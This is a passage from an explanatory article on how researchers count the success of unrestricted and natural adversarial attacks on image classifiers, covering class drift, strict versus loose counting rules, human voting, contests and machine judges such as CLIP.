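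The published rate of 88.8% doesn't measure how hard the classifier is to fool. If only one search in a hundred succeeded against a far better classifier, the attacker could keep searching until there were 1,000 images per digit, and the workers could still confirm 88.8% of them.

This matters for Song and colleagues' table of results, which sets the 88.8% beside the second classifier's guarantee. Under that guarantee, attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can succeed on no more than 5.8% of test images. The two percentages don't show how much stronger Song and colleagues' attack is, because the 5.8% is a share of ordinary test images, while the 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. Song and colleagues do say that they haven't broken the guarantee, which was never meant to cover newly generated images.

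#### The trouble with the digit 1

People confirmed far fewer of the images intended as a 1 than of those intended as any other digit. They confirmed 48.3% of the 1s with the first classifier and 57.3% with the second, compared with between 81% and 97% for the other nine digits. The digit 1 accounts for nearly two-fifths of all the images that failed the check, and leaving it out would raise the overall rates to 90.8% and 92.3%.

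Song and colleagues don't explain this. It may be because a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to draw it strangely and many ways to turn it into another digit. A search that selects only for changes in the classifier's answer might easily produce a 7.

Their attack does include a safeguard against this. It minimizes a sum of three terms. The first is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer, the second when the random vector stays near its starting point, and the third when another classifier, trained along with the GAN, still recognizes the requested class. The third term is the safeguard, but the published settings give it a weight of zero in all the attacks on handwritten digits and use it only for house numbers and faces. The 86.6% and 88.8% might have been higher with it, though nobody seems to have tested that.

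Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust the generator over the classifier when the two disagree. They consider a linear function with m inputs and n outputs, whose weights are random, independent and no larger than K. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is at most

4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

This limit falls as the number of outputs grows and rises with the number of inputs. A generator turns a short vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. The generator should therefore be less sensitive than the classifier to small changes in its input, so a small change to the vector is more likely to change the classifier's answer than to change the digit in the image.

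The argument is suggestive at best. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real networks aren't linear and that their weights aren't independent. An upper limit on how far each function can move also doesn't show which one moves further. And the first classifier's results for the digit 1 go against the argument, since people did not see the digit the generator was supposed to draw in 51.7% of the disagreements.

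#### A loose definition and a strict count

The formal definition in the same paper follows the loose rule. Suppose the intended digit is 1, the workers see a 7, and the classifier labels it 4. This image meets the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, but it counts as a failure in the experiment.

The loose rate for these images must lie between 86.6% and 100% for the first classifier, depending on the 1,341 or so rejected images. Some of these got a majority for "N/A" or no majority at all, some showed the digit that the classifier named, and some showed another unintended digit that the classifier also got wrong. Song and colleagues don't say how many fell into each group. The strict count does suit their purpose of showing that a generator can produce misclassified images of a chosen class.

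The strict and loose rules give the same rate in another of their experiments, where the classifier sorts photographs of faces into female and male. This holds if the attacker keeps only images with f(x) ≠ y and people can assign each one to a class. With only two classes, people who don't see the requested class y must agree with the classifier, so there is no error to count.

Song and colleagues handled transfer attacks especially well because they removed every digit image that had failed the human check before testing the rest on other classifiers. For the remaining images, o(x) = y, so all three rules give the same rate. The highest rates were 22.9% for the basic attack and 37.0% for a version that adds faint noise. These are ordinary error rates on correctly labeled images, so readers can interpret them without knowing about the rules.

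### The 43.5% and the lower bound

The attack by Lin and colleagues changes only the numbers that encode the class word in the prompt, which are called its token embedding. Each step adjusts them to reduce

L(f(x), y) + λR(ê, e)

Here e is the original embedding and ê is the adjusted one. If any wrong class counts as a success, L falls as the classifier becomes less confident in "broccoli". R measures the distance between ê and e, and λ sets its weight.

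R is meant to prevent class drift. If ê moves too far, the classifier's answer may change to "cauliflower" because the image now shows a cauliflower, and the new answer will be correct. Lin and colleagues say that λ can often be zero in practice, because an attack of only 20 small steps can't move the embedding far.

They support this with a series of images made by moving the embedding in a random direction by increasing amounts. The images kept their meaning as long as the movement was small. An attack, however, moves the embedding in whichever direction lowers the classifier's confidence in the label "broccoli", and turning the broccoli into something else is an effective way to do that. Tramèr and colleagues give an example of the difference, an image that still showed a goldfinch after random noise was added but not after a deliberate change of the same size.

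The class check therefore matters more for this attack than for most. The attack succeeded in 43.5% of runs when Lin and colleagues changed only the class word, 20% when they changed the embedding of the whole prompt, and 10% when they changed the random vector. They suggest that changing the class word works best because this word controls the content of the image most directly. For the same reason, changing the word is also the most direct way to change the image's class.

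The experiment used ten classes that are easy to tell apart by eye, such as lion, candle and forklift. It used 20 starting images per class, one for each run, and 87 of the 200 runs succeeded.

#### Two descriptions of success

The main text counts a run as a success if the classifier gets the image wrong at any step, which sounds like the assumed-label rule. The appendix also requires that the image still show the desired class, which Lin and colleagues judged themselves.

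If the main text were accurate, 43.5% would be only an upper limit on the strict rate. The appendix is probably more reliable, since it gives the condition as a formula and describes it as stricter than the paper's definition of a natural adversarial example. But someone who read only the main text, which is about two pages long, would learn the wrong rule.

#### Testing the claim

Lin and colleagues call their 43.5% a lower bound on the actual fooling rate. Their strict count excludes some images that their loose definition would include, such as one that was requested as broccoli, came out as a strawberry, and was classified as a cauliflower.

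The claim is correct for these 200 runs. Any image that meets the strict condition also meets the loose one, so all 87 successful runs would also succeed under the loose condition.

How far the loose rate exceeds 43.5% depends on how many of the other 113 runs contained a strawberry of this kind. If none did, the loose rate would be exactly 43.5%. If ten did, it would be 97/200, or 48.5%, and if all did, it would be 100%. Lin and colleagues give no count of such images, and counting them would mean checking up to 2,260 images from the unsuccessful runs.

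The lower bound of 43.5% applies only to these 200 runs. Other classes could well be harder to attack or more prone to drift, and a repeat of the experiment could give a lower rate. With 87 successes in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 50%, even if we treat the runs as independent. The bound also depends on the judges, who knew which class each image was supposed to show. If they accepted some doubtful lions, the true strict rate is below 43.5%, and the loose rate might be too.

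### Class drift when nobody looks

Many later papers report rates under the assumed-label rule. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) write the rule into their definition in *AdvDiff*, where an unrestricted adversarial example is any image that the generator makes for class y and that the classifier doesn't label y. They say in the surrounding text that people should still see y, but the formula has no oracle.

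Dai and colleagues call an image "flipped-label" if it shows the class the attacker wanted the classifier to output instead of the class requested from the generator. They report that attacks on GANs often produce such images, and they note that the success rate can't reveal them. In their tests against an ImageNet classifier, their own diffusion attack scored 99.8% and a version of Song and colleagues' attack using BigGAN, a large GAN, scored 96.8%, so the two attacks look about equally good by success rate alone.

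To separate them, Dai and colleagues use measures of image quality, including recall, which is roughly the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. They take a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels. With BigGAN, recall rose from 0.21 without an attack to 0.35 with one, while with their own generator it rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but recall is measured over a whole batch, so it can't show whether 5% or 50% of the images have flipped.

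Using a strict count, Lin and colleagues also ran Song and colleagues' method on BigGAN and got a fooling rate of 14.0%, compared with Dai and colleagues' 96.8% for nearly the same attack. Only part of this gap can come from the counting rule. In some of the failed runs, the image hardly changed and the classifier was still right, which is a failure under any rule. In others, the image became nonsense, which the assumed-label rule would have counted as a success. Lin and colleagues don't say how many runs failed in each way.

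#### Drift in transfer attacks

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues reran Lin and colleagues' SD-NAE attack on a larger set of classes and measured a fooling rate of 55.15% under the assumed-label rule. They also say that nearly half of the attack's images were invalid, typically because their labels were misaligned.

This isn't enough to work out a strict rate, which would require a count of the valid images among the apparent successes. Suppose exactly half of all the images were invalid. If the classifier's answer differed from y on all of those, only about 5% of the images would be strict successes. If nearly all the mistakes were on valid images, the strict rate could be as high as 50%. If "half" refers only to the images that fooled the classifier, the strict rate is about 28%.

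SD-NAE targeted ResNet-50, but its images had fooling rates of 57.33% on Inception-v3 and 61.51% on MLP-Mixer, which the attack had never used. The fooling rate of Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' own attack dropped from 99.18% on ResNet-50 to about 50% on each of the others. A drop is normal because different networks make different mistakes.

Class drift would explain why SD-NAE's rate didn't fall. If a requested broccoli has turned into a cauliflower, every good classifier will label it a cauliflower, and the assumed-label rule will count them all as fooled. Drifted images therefore transfer almost perfectly, far more often than real errors do. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues make essentially this argument about the high transfer rates of rival attacks. Drift may not be the only cause, because ResNet-50 already missed 28% of the images they generated without any attack.

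They conclude that only the rates on the attacked classifier are reliable. That seems too generous, because an image that has drifted from its intended class also counts as a success there, and the 55.15% includes any such images.

#### Aiming for the border between two classes

Collins and colleagues observed that real photographs that fool classifiers often contain features of the wrong class. Their attack deliberately adds such features, at the risk of changing the image's class. It guides the generator partly with the ordinary prompt and partly with a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". They want enough banana to mislead the classifier, but not so much that people stop seeing a burger.

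Whether they get this balance right depends on o(x), which their success rate doesn't include. If the resulting image shows a burger with a banana beside it, "banana" is arguably a correct answer, and none of the three rules allows for that.

When any misclassification counts as success, the attack targets the class whose name is closest in meaning to the requested one. This produces better-looking images, but it presumably also makes it harder to notice when an image has drifted out of its intended class, since turning one breed of dog into a similar one takes only a few small changes.

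Collins and colleagues point out one case where the rate is misleading. They built images against three classifiers and tested each set on nine. For two of the three, attacks with a randomly chosen target class had lower rates than attacks that accepted a similar class (56.8% against 68.2%, and 55.2% against 67.4%). For the strongest classifier, a large network called ViT-H, attacks with a random target had the higher rate, 73.2% against 69.7%. They attribute this to visible defects in the images, which "artificially inflate" the rate. In the broccoli batch, the images with such defects would be the unrecognizable ones, which raise the assumed-label rate but not the other two.

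### How much drift there is

Software engineers have studied class drift more directly than most researchers who design attacks. They generate images to test a classifier as they would generate inputs to test any other program, and they call the condition o(x) = y "label preservation".

Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five tools of this kind in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Each tool changes an image with a known label and assumes that the label still applies. Using 220 human assessors, they found that it doesn't always. They also tried two automatic checkers, which accepted 84% of the generated images as valid.

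Those checkers can't detect drift. Each one uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, and rejects any image that the network reconstructs badly. A neatly drawn 5 passes even if the tool was supposed to produce a 3. The checkers can remove unrecognizable images from a batch, but not the cauliflowers that the classifier named correctly.

We can compute both the strict and the assumed-label rate from counts in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues compared a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE) as image generators. A VAE compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds it. Each attempt begins with an image that the classifier labels correctly. A search then makes random changes to the vector behind the image, keeps the most promising versions,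 combines them, and repeats these steps up to 250 times. It stops at the first image that the classifier doesn't label y.

The search ranks images by the classifier's confidence in y minus its highest confidence in any other class. This score doesn't depend on what people see in the image, so an intended 3 that has become a perfect 5 scores better than a strange 3 that only just fools the classifier.

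Two people then looked at each misclassified image. They chose the class that it showed or marked it as invalid. These are the results for the larger of two step sizes:

| Images of | Generator | Attempts | f(x) ≠ y | Recognizable | People see y | Assumed-label rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 | 100% | 36% |
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 97% | 42% |
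| Handwritten digits | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 100% | 14% |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 100% | 4% |
| Teddy bears | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 100% | 27% |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 100% | 53% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 100% | 86% |

The assumed-label rates are all close to 100%, while the strict rates range from 4% to 86%. For handwritten digits, the choice of rule reverses the ranking. The GAN has the lowest rate under the assumed-label rule but the highest under the strict rule, where its rate is three times the diffusion model's.

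The loose rate isn't available, but it must lie between the strict rate and the share of attempts that gave a recognizable image. For the diffusion model's handwritten digits, that range is 14% to 40%. Maryam and colleagues don't report whether the classifier mislabeled the 23 recognizable digits that didn't show y.

Some of the strict rates are probably too low, because Maryam and colleagues didn't count an image as valid if the two people disagreed about it, but it still counts as an attempt here. Some of the drift may also have been present in the starting images. Maryam and colleagues checked that the classifier gave the right answer for each one, but they didn't ask people what it showed. The diffusion model had learned from color pictures and had to adapt to small gray digits, so a few of its starting images could have been wrong.

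Even so, the differences are too large to attribute to the procedure. Among recognizable images from a single kind of generator, diffusion models, people saw the requested pizza 86% of the time but the requested teddy bear only 56% of the time. Together with the digit 1 in Song and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that drift measured on one class can't be assumed to be the same for the rest.

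The results also cast doubt on the idea that small steps keep the class intact. With the diffusion model, 39 of 79 recognizable teddy bears kept their class when the initial step was a tenth of the size, compared with 46 of 82 for the larger step. Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger steps do more harm. This is probably because a search with small steps takes more of them. For the teddy bears, it needed 48 rounds on average, compared with seven for the larger step, and it doubles its step size whenever it gets stuck. Drift presumably depends on how far the search goes in total.

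### Choosing a rule

The strict rule is right for a claim about an attack or about a particular class. If someone says that an attack produces broccoli that ResNet-50 can't recognize, the images must show broccoli. The rule is also right for a set of images that other people will use for testing or training with y as the label. Every drifted image in such a set has the wrong label, and a classifier that trains on it will learn to label some cauliflowers as broccoli.

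The strict rule also takes less work to apply than it might seem, because people only have to look at the images where f(x) ≠ y and check whether each one shows y. In the broccoli batch, that means checking 47 images instead of 100. However, the rule discards nine real errors.

The case for the loose rule is that someone measuring how often a classifier is wrong has no reason to discard images that don't show their intended class. If the prompt asked for broccoli but the image shows a strawberry, and the classifier labels it a cauliflower, the error matters just as much to someone relying on the classifier.

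But the loose rule takes more work. People have to check the images where f(x) = y as well, or they'll miss the three cauliflowers that the classifier called broccoli. They also have to decide whether each drifted image shows anything on the classifier's list. When the prompt "drake" produces the performer Drake, ImageNet has no class for him, so any answer would be wrong. Finally, they have to group the results by what they saw in the images, not by what the attacker requested. Otherwise, errors on images of strawberries will be counted as errors on broccoli.

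A loose rate can also overstate an attack's success. If a generator often produces images that don't match its prompt but happen to be hard to classify, it will score well without doing what the attacker wanted. A loose rate is fine for finding a classifier's weaknesses, but a poor basis for saying one attack method gives better control than another.

The assumed-label rule takes much less work than labeling images by vote. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each version of their attack. Three attacked classifiers and two ways of choosing the target class bring the total to 12,000 images, which would take 60,000 votes to label at five votes per image. A computer can apply the assumed-label rule to all of them, for all nine test classifiers, with very little work. While researchers are still adjusting an attack, a quick, rough number may be enough.

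The saving is less impressive for a final result. The class that people see in an image doesn't depend on the classifier, so one set of labels would serve for all nine classifiers. Labeling an image five times would also probably take less time than generating it, which took about 103 seconds per image, or about two weeks of computing for all 12,000.

People also don't need to label every image. By the equation above, the strict rate is the assumed-label rate times the share of apparent mistakes in which people see y, and a random sample of those mistakes is enough to estimate that share. Suppose the assumed-label rate is 47% and people see y in 256 of 400 randomly chosen mistakes, which is 64%, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way. The strict rate is then about 30%, give or take 2 points.

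## Who decides what the image shows

The strict and loose rules both treat o(x) as one correct answer. Wang and colleagues could do the same because they assumed an oracle without noise. In an experiment, the oracle is usually a handful of people who don't always agree, so researchers need a way to turn several answers into one. They use four:

- Majority: more than half of the people must name the same class. Song and colleagues did this with five crowd workers.
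- Most frequent label: the class with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. Fazlija and colleagues' definition works this way.
- Unanimity: everyone must name the same class.
- Inspection: the researchers look at the images themselves, as Lin and colleagues did.

Suppose an attacker prompts for broccoli and gets an image of a pale vegetable, which the classifier labels "cauliflower". Of five people shown the image, three say broccoli, one says cauliflower and one can't tell. By majority, o(x) is broccoli, so the attack succeeds. If the label must be unanimous, the image has no class and the attack doesn't count as a success. If one of the three had said "cabbage" instead, broccoli would still be the most common label but would no longer have a majority. A researcher who knew the prompt might well accept the image in either case.

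The number of voters matters too, and it works in opposite directions for majority and unanimity. If each person independently says "broccoli" with a fixed probability, these are the chances that an image passes as broccoli:

| Chance that one person says broccoli | Majority of 5 | All of 3 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% | 59% |
| 60% | 68% | 22% | 8% |

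If an attack's images all belong in the middle row and rejected images count as failures, requiring unanimity among five instead of a majority would cut its strict fooling rate by about 40%, with no change in the images or the classifier.

Requiring unanimity makes sense when someone presents a single image as proof of a classifier's mistake. It is less suitable for estimating how often a classifier errs, because it discards the images that people find hard, many of which are probably hard for classifiers too.

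### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a contest that relies on people agreeing unanimously about what an image shows. Defenders would submit models that classify an image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers, with full access to each model, would submit any image. A single confident mistake would defeat a model, and the first model to go 90 days without one would win half the prize money. To rule out models that always abstain, the organizers required each model to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly.

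At least three people would judge each submitted image, answering separately whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. The strongest answer, "definitely yes", included a statement that the person was confident nobody else would guess "no". Judges therefore had to predict each other's answers as well as give their own.

An image would count only if everyone answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. It couldn't be a toy, drawing or sculpture, but a photorealistic rendering was allowed. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they found an accepted image ambiguous.

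These rules would reject many valid images, but that matters little when an attacker needs only one mistake. An attacker whose image failed could send another, up to ten a day. The same rules would be a poor basis for a fooling rate, since they exclude photographs that often fool classifiers, such as one of a bird half hidden by leaves.

The full contest seems never to have started. The organizers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two of which changed pixels and one of which shifted and rotated the image. According to the scoreboard in the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository on GitHub, an ordinary ImageNet network got 100% on clean images but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on everything. (All of these scores let the model abstain on a fifth of the images.)

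In April 2020, the organizers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the contest, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A December 2025 listing of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository shows no code changes after September 2020. The organizers used unanimous votes to choose the ordinary photographs for their dataset, but there is no sign that anyone applied the unanimity rule to images from unrestricted attacks.

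### A contest that used majority votes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that did reach the voting stage. About a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs that the target classifiers had labeled correctly. In the final round, five people compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether its meaning had changed, and rated its quality out of five. An image scored zero if the majority saw a change of meaning. Otherwise, its score was its average quality rating divided by five.

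The voters didn't have to name the class, which helps with ImageNet because someone who has never heard of a Chesapeake Bay retriever can still say that two pictures show the same dog. Seeing the original may also make voters more lenient, since they then know what they are supposed to see in the altered copy.

The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000, and the second team 2,114. The second team apparently fooled the classifier more often than the winners did, but with images that scored worse. The winners report that their fooling images scored an average of 2.85 out of 5, and the second team's 2.3. Dividing the final scores by these averages gives final-round fooling rates of about 78% for the winners and 92% for the second team. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the second team's high place to the good quality of its images, because it had the lowest fooling rates of the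 top five in the earlier rounds.

Both figures include images whose meaning had changed, so neither is a strict rate. A confirmed image earned at most one point, so the winners must have had at least 2,210 confirmed images. Their strict rate was therefore between 44% and 78%, and the second team's was between 42% and 92%. The votes alone would give the exact rates, but the published score combines them with the quality marks.

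### How long people look

People's answers about an image can also depend on how long they see it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each. A rapid series of random black-and-white patterns followed each image to interrupt further processing. People then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

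The researchers had altered some of the images to make ten neural networks choose the wrong one of the two classes. The changes, at 32 steps on the 256-step scale of pixel values, were large enough to notice but too small to change what people generally saw when they had unlimited time. As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image, which degrades the image about as much but hardly affects the networks.

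In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered images than on the clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on the altered images than on the controls. The comparison with the controls matters more, because any added noise might lower accuracy. Averaged over all participants, the difference from the controls was clear in the cat-and-dog and vegetable sessions, and borderline in the spider-and-snake sessions.

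In another part of the experiment, neither available answer was correct. The image might show an airplane that the researchers had altered to push the networks toward classifying it as a dog, and people had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the alteration did more than make the image hard to see.

A very short look cuts off the later stages of vision, in which the brain goes back over its first impression. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this makes human vision work more like a neural network, which processes an image in a single pass. If so, short viewing makes the human oracle more like the classifier it is supposed to check.

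People who briefly saw one of their altered spider images often took it for a snake, while people with more time were far more likely to see a spider. If a classifier says "snake", that counts as an error when judged by the people with more time, but not when judged by many of those who saw the image briefly. Short viewing can also add false errors, because people made some mistakes even on clean images. Under the loose rule, a classifier that correctly says "cat" would be marked wrong whenever the hurried voters said "dog".

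Elsayed and colleagues point out that if a mistake meant a departure from human judgment, nobody could fool a human. They avoid this problem by taking the label of the original photograph as the truth. Their approach works only while the changes are small, and an image made from scratch has no original label. For such an image, the best available oracle is people with unlimited time to look.

Crowd workers on a labeling site have no 63-millisecond limit, but they usually earn a fixed amount per task, so many presumably look at each image for only a second or two. Researchers could easily report the median viewing time.

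### Two objects, or none on the list

Voting also assumes that each image has one correct class. If there were a lit candle next to the broccoli, three people might say "broccoli" and two "candle". Under majority voting, a classifier that answers "candle" would be wrong, although there is a candle in the picture. People could also split 3–2 over whether a vegetable is broccoli or cauliflower, so the vote count alone doesn't show whether they disagree about what they see or have named different objects.

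One remedy is to exclude such images. Brown and colleagues' two questions would rule out a bird perched on a bicycle, and Chen and colleagues required "singleness of the semantics", meaning that an altered image should have only one meaning. Another is to let o(x) be a set of classes and to count an error only if f(x) isn't in it. That doesn't require people to check all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each apparent mistake, they need to answer only two questions:

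- Does the image show y?
- Does it show f(x)?

A "yes" followed by a "no" is a clear strict success. Two "yes" answers mean that the classifier named something that is really there.

The second question matters most for attacks that deliberately mix two classes, like the one by Collins and colleagues. If an attack aiming for the label "toilet paper" puts a roll next to the requested tiger, people who answer only the first question will wrongly confirm that the attack succeeded.

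For images that show nothing on the list, the oracle needs more possible answers. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, give it two: ν for any other natural image, and φ for an unnatural or noisy one. They attack object detectors, which find and label objects within a picture and can also report that there is nothing to find. A false-positive adversarial example is then an image x such that

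o(x) = ν, and d(x) is one of the K listed classes

where d(x) is the detector's answer. This definition only makes sense for a model that can decline to answer, which an ordinary classifier can't.

Kotuliak and colleagues used a GAN that generates company logos to search for logos that a detector misidentifies as traffic signs. With up to 2,000 steps per attempt, they succeeded in 67%, 76% and 5% of attempts against three detectors. The detector with the 5% rate was also the worst at finding real signs, so a low rate here does not prove that a detector is good.

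The researchers did not ask people to label the logos. They assumed that o(x) = ν because the GAN had been trained on logos. This is the assumed-label rule with "not a traffic sign" as the intended class. But a search for logos that a detector classifies as warning signs might well produce a red triangle that also looks like a warning sign to a driver. Asking a few people whether each logo looked like a traffic sign would have settled the question.

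#### Stop signs that people don't see

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) did have people judge the images. They prompted image generators for stop signs without the features that people rely on, such as a blue stop sign, a square one, or one with "hello" written on it. When they changed the text, five detectors still found a stop sign in an average of 88% of the images from one generator. They also asked 82 people whether such images contained a stop sign, and only 7% of the answers were "yes".

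All three counting rules handle this case badly. The prompt is for a stop sign, so y is "stop sign" and f(x) = y. The strict and assumed-label rules both require f(x) ≠ y, so neither counts any successes. The loose rule counts the image only if the oracle has an answer like ν for "some other sign".

The 7% may understate how many of the images show a stop sign, because people said "yes" to only 65% of real photographs of stop signs. If they recognize stop signs in these images at the same rate, and never see one where there is none, then about 7/65, or 11%, of the images show a stop sign. The share that doesn't would be 89% instead of 93%, a small correction that does not change the main finding.

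Two other problems are harder to correct. First, the 88% covers all 50 images for that prompt, while people saw only three images per prompt, which the researchers had picked from those that fooled at least one detector. The two percentages therefore can't be combined into a single fooling rate. Second, a person who says that a red octagon reading "hello" is not a stop sign may have picked out the same features as the detector but have a stricter definition of a stop sign. The stricter definition is the right one for a driver, but in that case the detector's error is in the definition it learned, and it may have picked out the features correctly.

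### Machines as judges

Collecting votes from people costs money, so many researchers let another model decide what an image shows. Song and colleagues, for example, used an auxiliary classifier to hold some of their generated images to the requested class. But when two models disagree about an image, either can be wrong. *Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models* describes a search for images that a classifier doesn't recognize as what the prompt requested, and treats them as failures of the generator rather than the classifier. It then needed a study with people to confirm that the classifier wasn't at fault.

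Another option is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It scores how well an image fits a text such as "a photo of broccoli". *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) proposes a method for making puzzle images that people can read but software can't. The method uses CLIP to steer the generator towards the prompt, and the evaluation then uses the CLIP score to measure image quality, so a high score partly reflects the steering.

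*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP and related models on natural adversarial photographs and on images with misleading words written over them. Both kinds of image lowered the models' accuracy, and versions of CLIP hardened against small pixel changes sometimes did even worse.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, reject CLIP as a judge because it would limit the test to images that CLIP itself gets right. Instead, they require the generator to make a second, harmless image next to each adversarial one. Their relative success rate is

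(pairs where the attack succeeds and the classifier gets the harmless image right) / (pairs where the classifier gets the harmless image right)

If the classifier recognizes 80 of 100 harmless images and the adversarial partners of 40 of those fool it, the rate is 50%. Counting only those 80 pairs removes many cases in which the generator misunderstood the prompt. However, a correctly recognized harmless image is good evidence of what its partner shows only if the two look alike. On a standard measure of visual difference, the pairs from Hu and colleagues' own attack were only 0.03 apart, but those from SD-NAE were 0.46 apart, so SD-NAE's harmless images are little evidence of what its adversarial ones show.

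Broader classes also make the judge's job easier. When the prompt is "great white shark", the answer "tiger shark" no longer counts as a successful attack, because the classifier has to name something that isn't a shark. Many people couldn't tell the two sharks apart either, so broader classes are a sensible choice whenever ordinary people are the oracle. When the attacks were built on ResNet-50, SD-NAE's relative rate was 47.4% with the original ImageNet classes and 31.8% with the broader ones. The prompts changed as well, so the classes may not explain the whole drop.

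### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text, so it can replace a human voter directly. Several studies from 2026 have measured how well these models' judgments agree with people's, though mostly on tasks other than naming the class of an adversarial image.

One of the highest figures comes from *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), where the judge agreed with people on 99.0% of 300 items. But the judge received the correct answer along with the image and only had to decide whether another model's answer matched it. A generated image comes with a prompt but no known correct answer, and the judge has to decide whether the image fits the prompt.

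*DifFRACT* (2026) is closer to the task, because its judge labeled what generated images show. In four of five experiments with three human annotators, the judge agreed with an individual annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. It did much worse when asked whether a reflection was gone, answering yes for only 16 of 85 images, while the human annotator did so for 44. A judge that is as good as a person on some visual questions can evidently still be badly biased on others.

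A judge can also agree well with human labels and still flag too many responses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studies models that answer a question about a missing picture as if they had it. It measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people reached 0.67 on whether a response was of this kind, and a judge that could see the images reached 0.63 against the final human labels. That judge caught 96% of the real cases, but only 60% of the cases it flagged were real, so it flagged about 0.96/0.60, or 1.6 times, as many responses as it should have. A judge that saw only the text flagged about twice as many.

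The comparison also has to be with actual people. *VisInject* (2026) reports how well a model judge agrees with a "human" labeler that was actually another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

### When the judge shares errors

Suppose that an attack produces 1,000 images intended as broccoli, and the classifier gives another answer for 400 of them. People see broccoli in 240 of the 400, so the strict fooling rate is 24%. Three machine judges now replace the people:

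| Judge | Accepts, of the 240 with broccoli | Accepts, of the 160 without | Agrees with people | Measured strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated errors | 216 | 16 | 90% | 23.2% |
| Has the classifier's weaknesses | 144 | 16 | 72% | 16.0% |
| Helped to steer the attack | 216 | 80 | 74% | 29.6% |

The judge with unrelated errors is wrong about 40 images. It rejects 24 that show broccoli and accepts 16 that don't, so its errors mostly cancel out.

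A judge that resembles the classifier does worse. The attack selected the 240 broccoli images because a neural network fails to recognize them, and a similar network will tend to fail on the same ones, so real errors are left out of the count. If the judge is the classifier itself, it rejects all 400 images and the strict rate is zero.

If the attack used the judge for guidance, the measured rate is instead too high, because the attack keeps images that the judge labels broccoli, including some that people don't. This is the risk with CLIP when it both steers a generator and grades the results. A judge could have both problems, and we can't tell from agreement alone which has the larger effect. With agreement of 72% and 74%, the fooling rates were 16.0% and 29.6%.

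If a is the share of true broccoli images that the judge accepts, b the share of the others that it accepts, and A the assumed-label rate, then

measured rate = a × strict rate + b × (A − strict rate)

and solving for the strict rate gives

strict rate = (measured rate − bA) / (a − b)

For the judge that shares the classifier's weaknesses, a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and A = 0.4, so the strict rate is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.5 = 24%, as expected.

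The correction works only if a and b are measured on the images that fooled the classifier. If someone instead measures this judge on ordinary generated images and finds a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.8 = 15%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 16%.

Measuring a and b properly requires people to label a random sample of the apparent mistakes. That sample alone gives an estimate of the strict rate, so for a single attack the machine judge adds little except some precision. The judge is more useful for comparing many versions of one attack, provided people check a new sample whenever the attack, the classes or the victim classifier changes.

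## What makes an image natural

Even when people agree that an image shows broccoli, someone has to decide whether it is natural enough to count. In terms of the definitions, this means deciding which images belong to S. Researchers have used at least four tests:

- nobody has altered the photograph
- a generative model is likely to produce the image
- people find it realistic
- people rate it about the same as images from the original dataset

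An image can count as natural under one test but not under another. A black-and-white photograph of a market stall may be unaltered, but Fazlija and colleagues told participants in their rating study to mark greyscale pictures as "modified".

### Unmodified photographs

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, the best-known collection that relies on the first test. The collection contains 7,500 real photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers chose classes that would be bad mistakes to confuse, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and left out pairs of nearly identical terriers and overlapping classes such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

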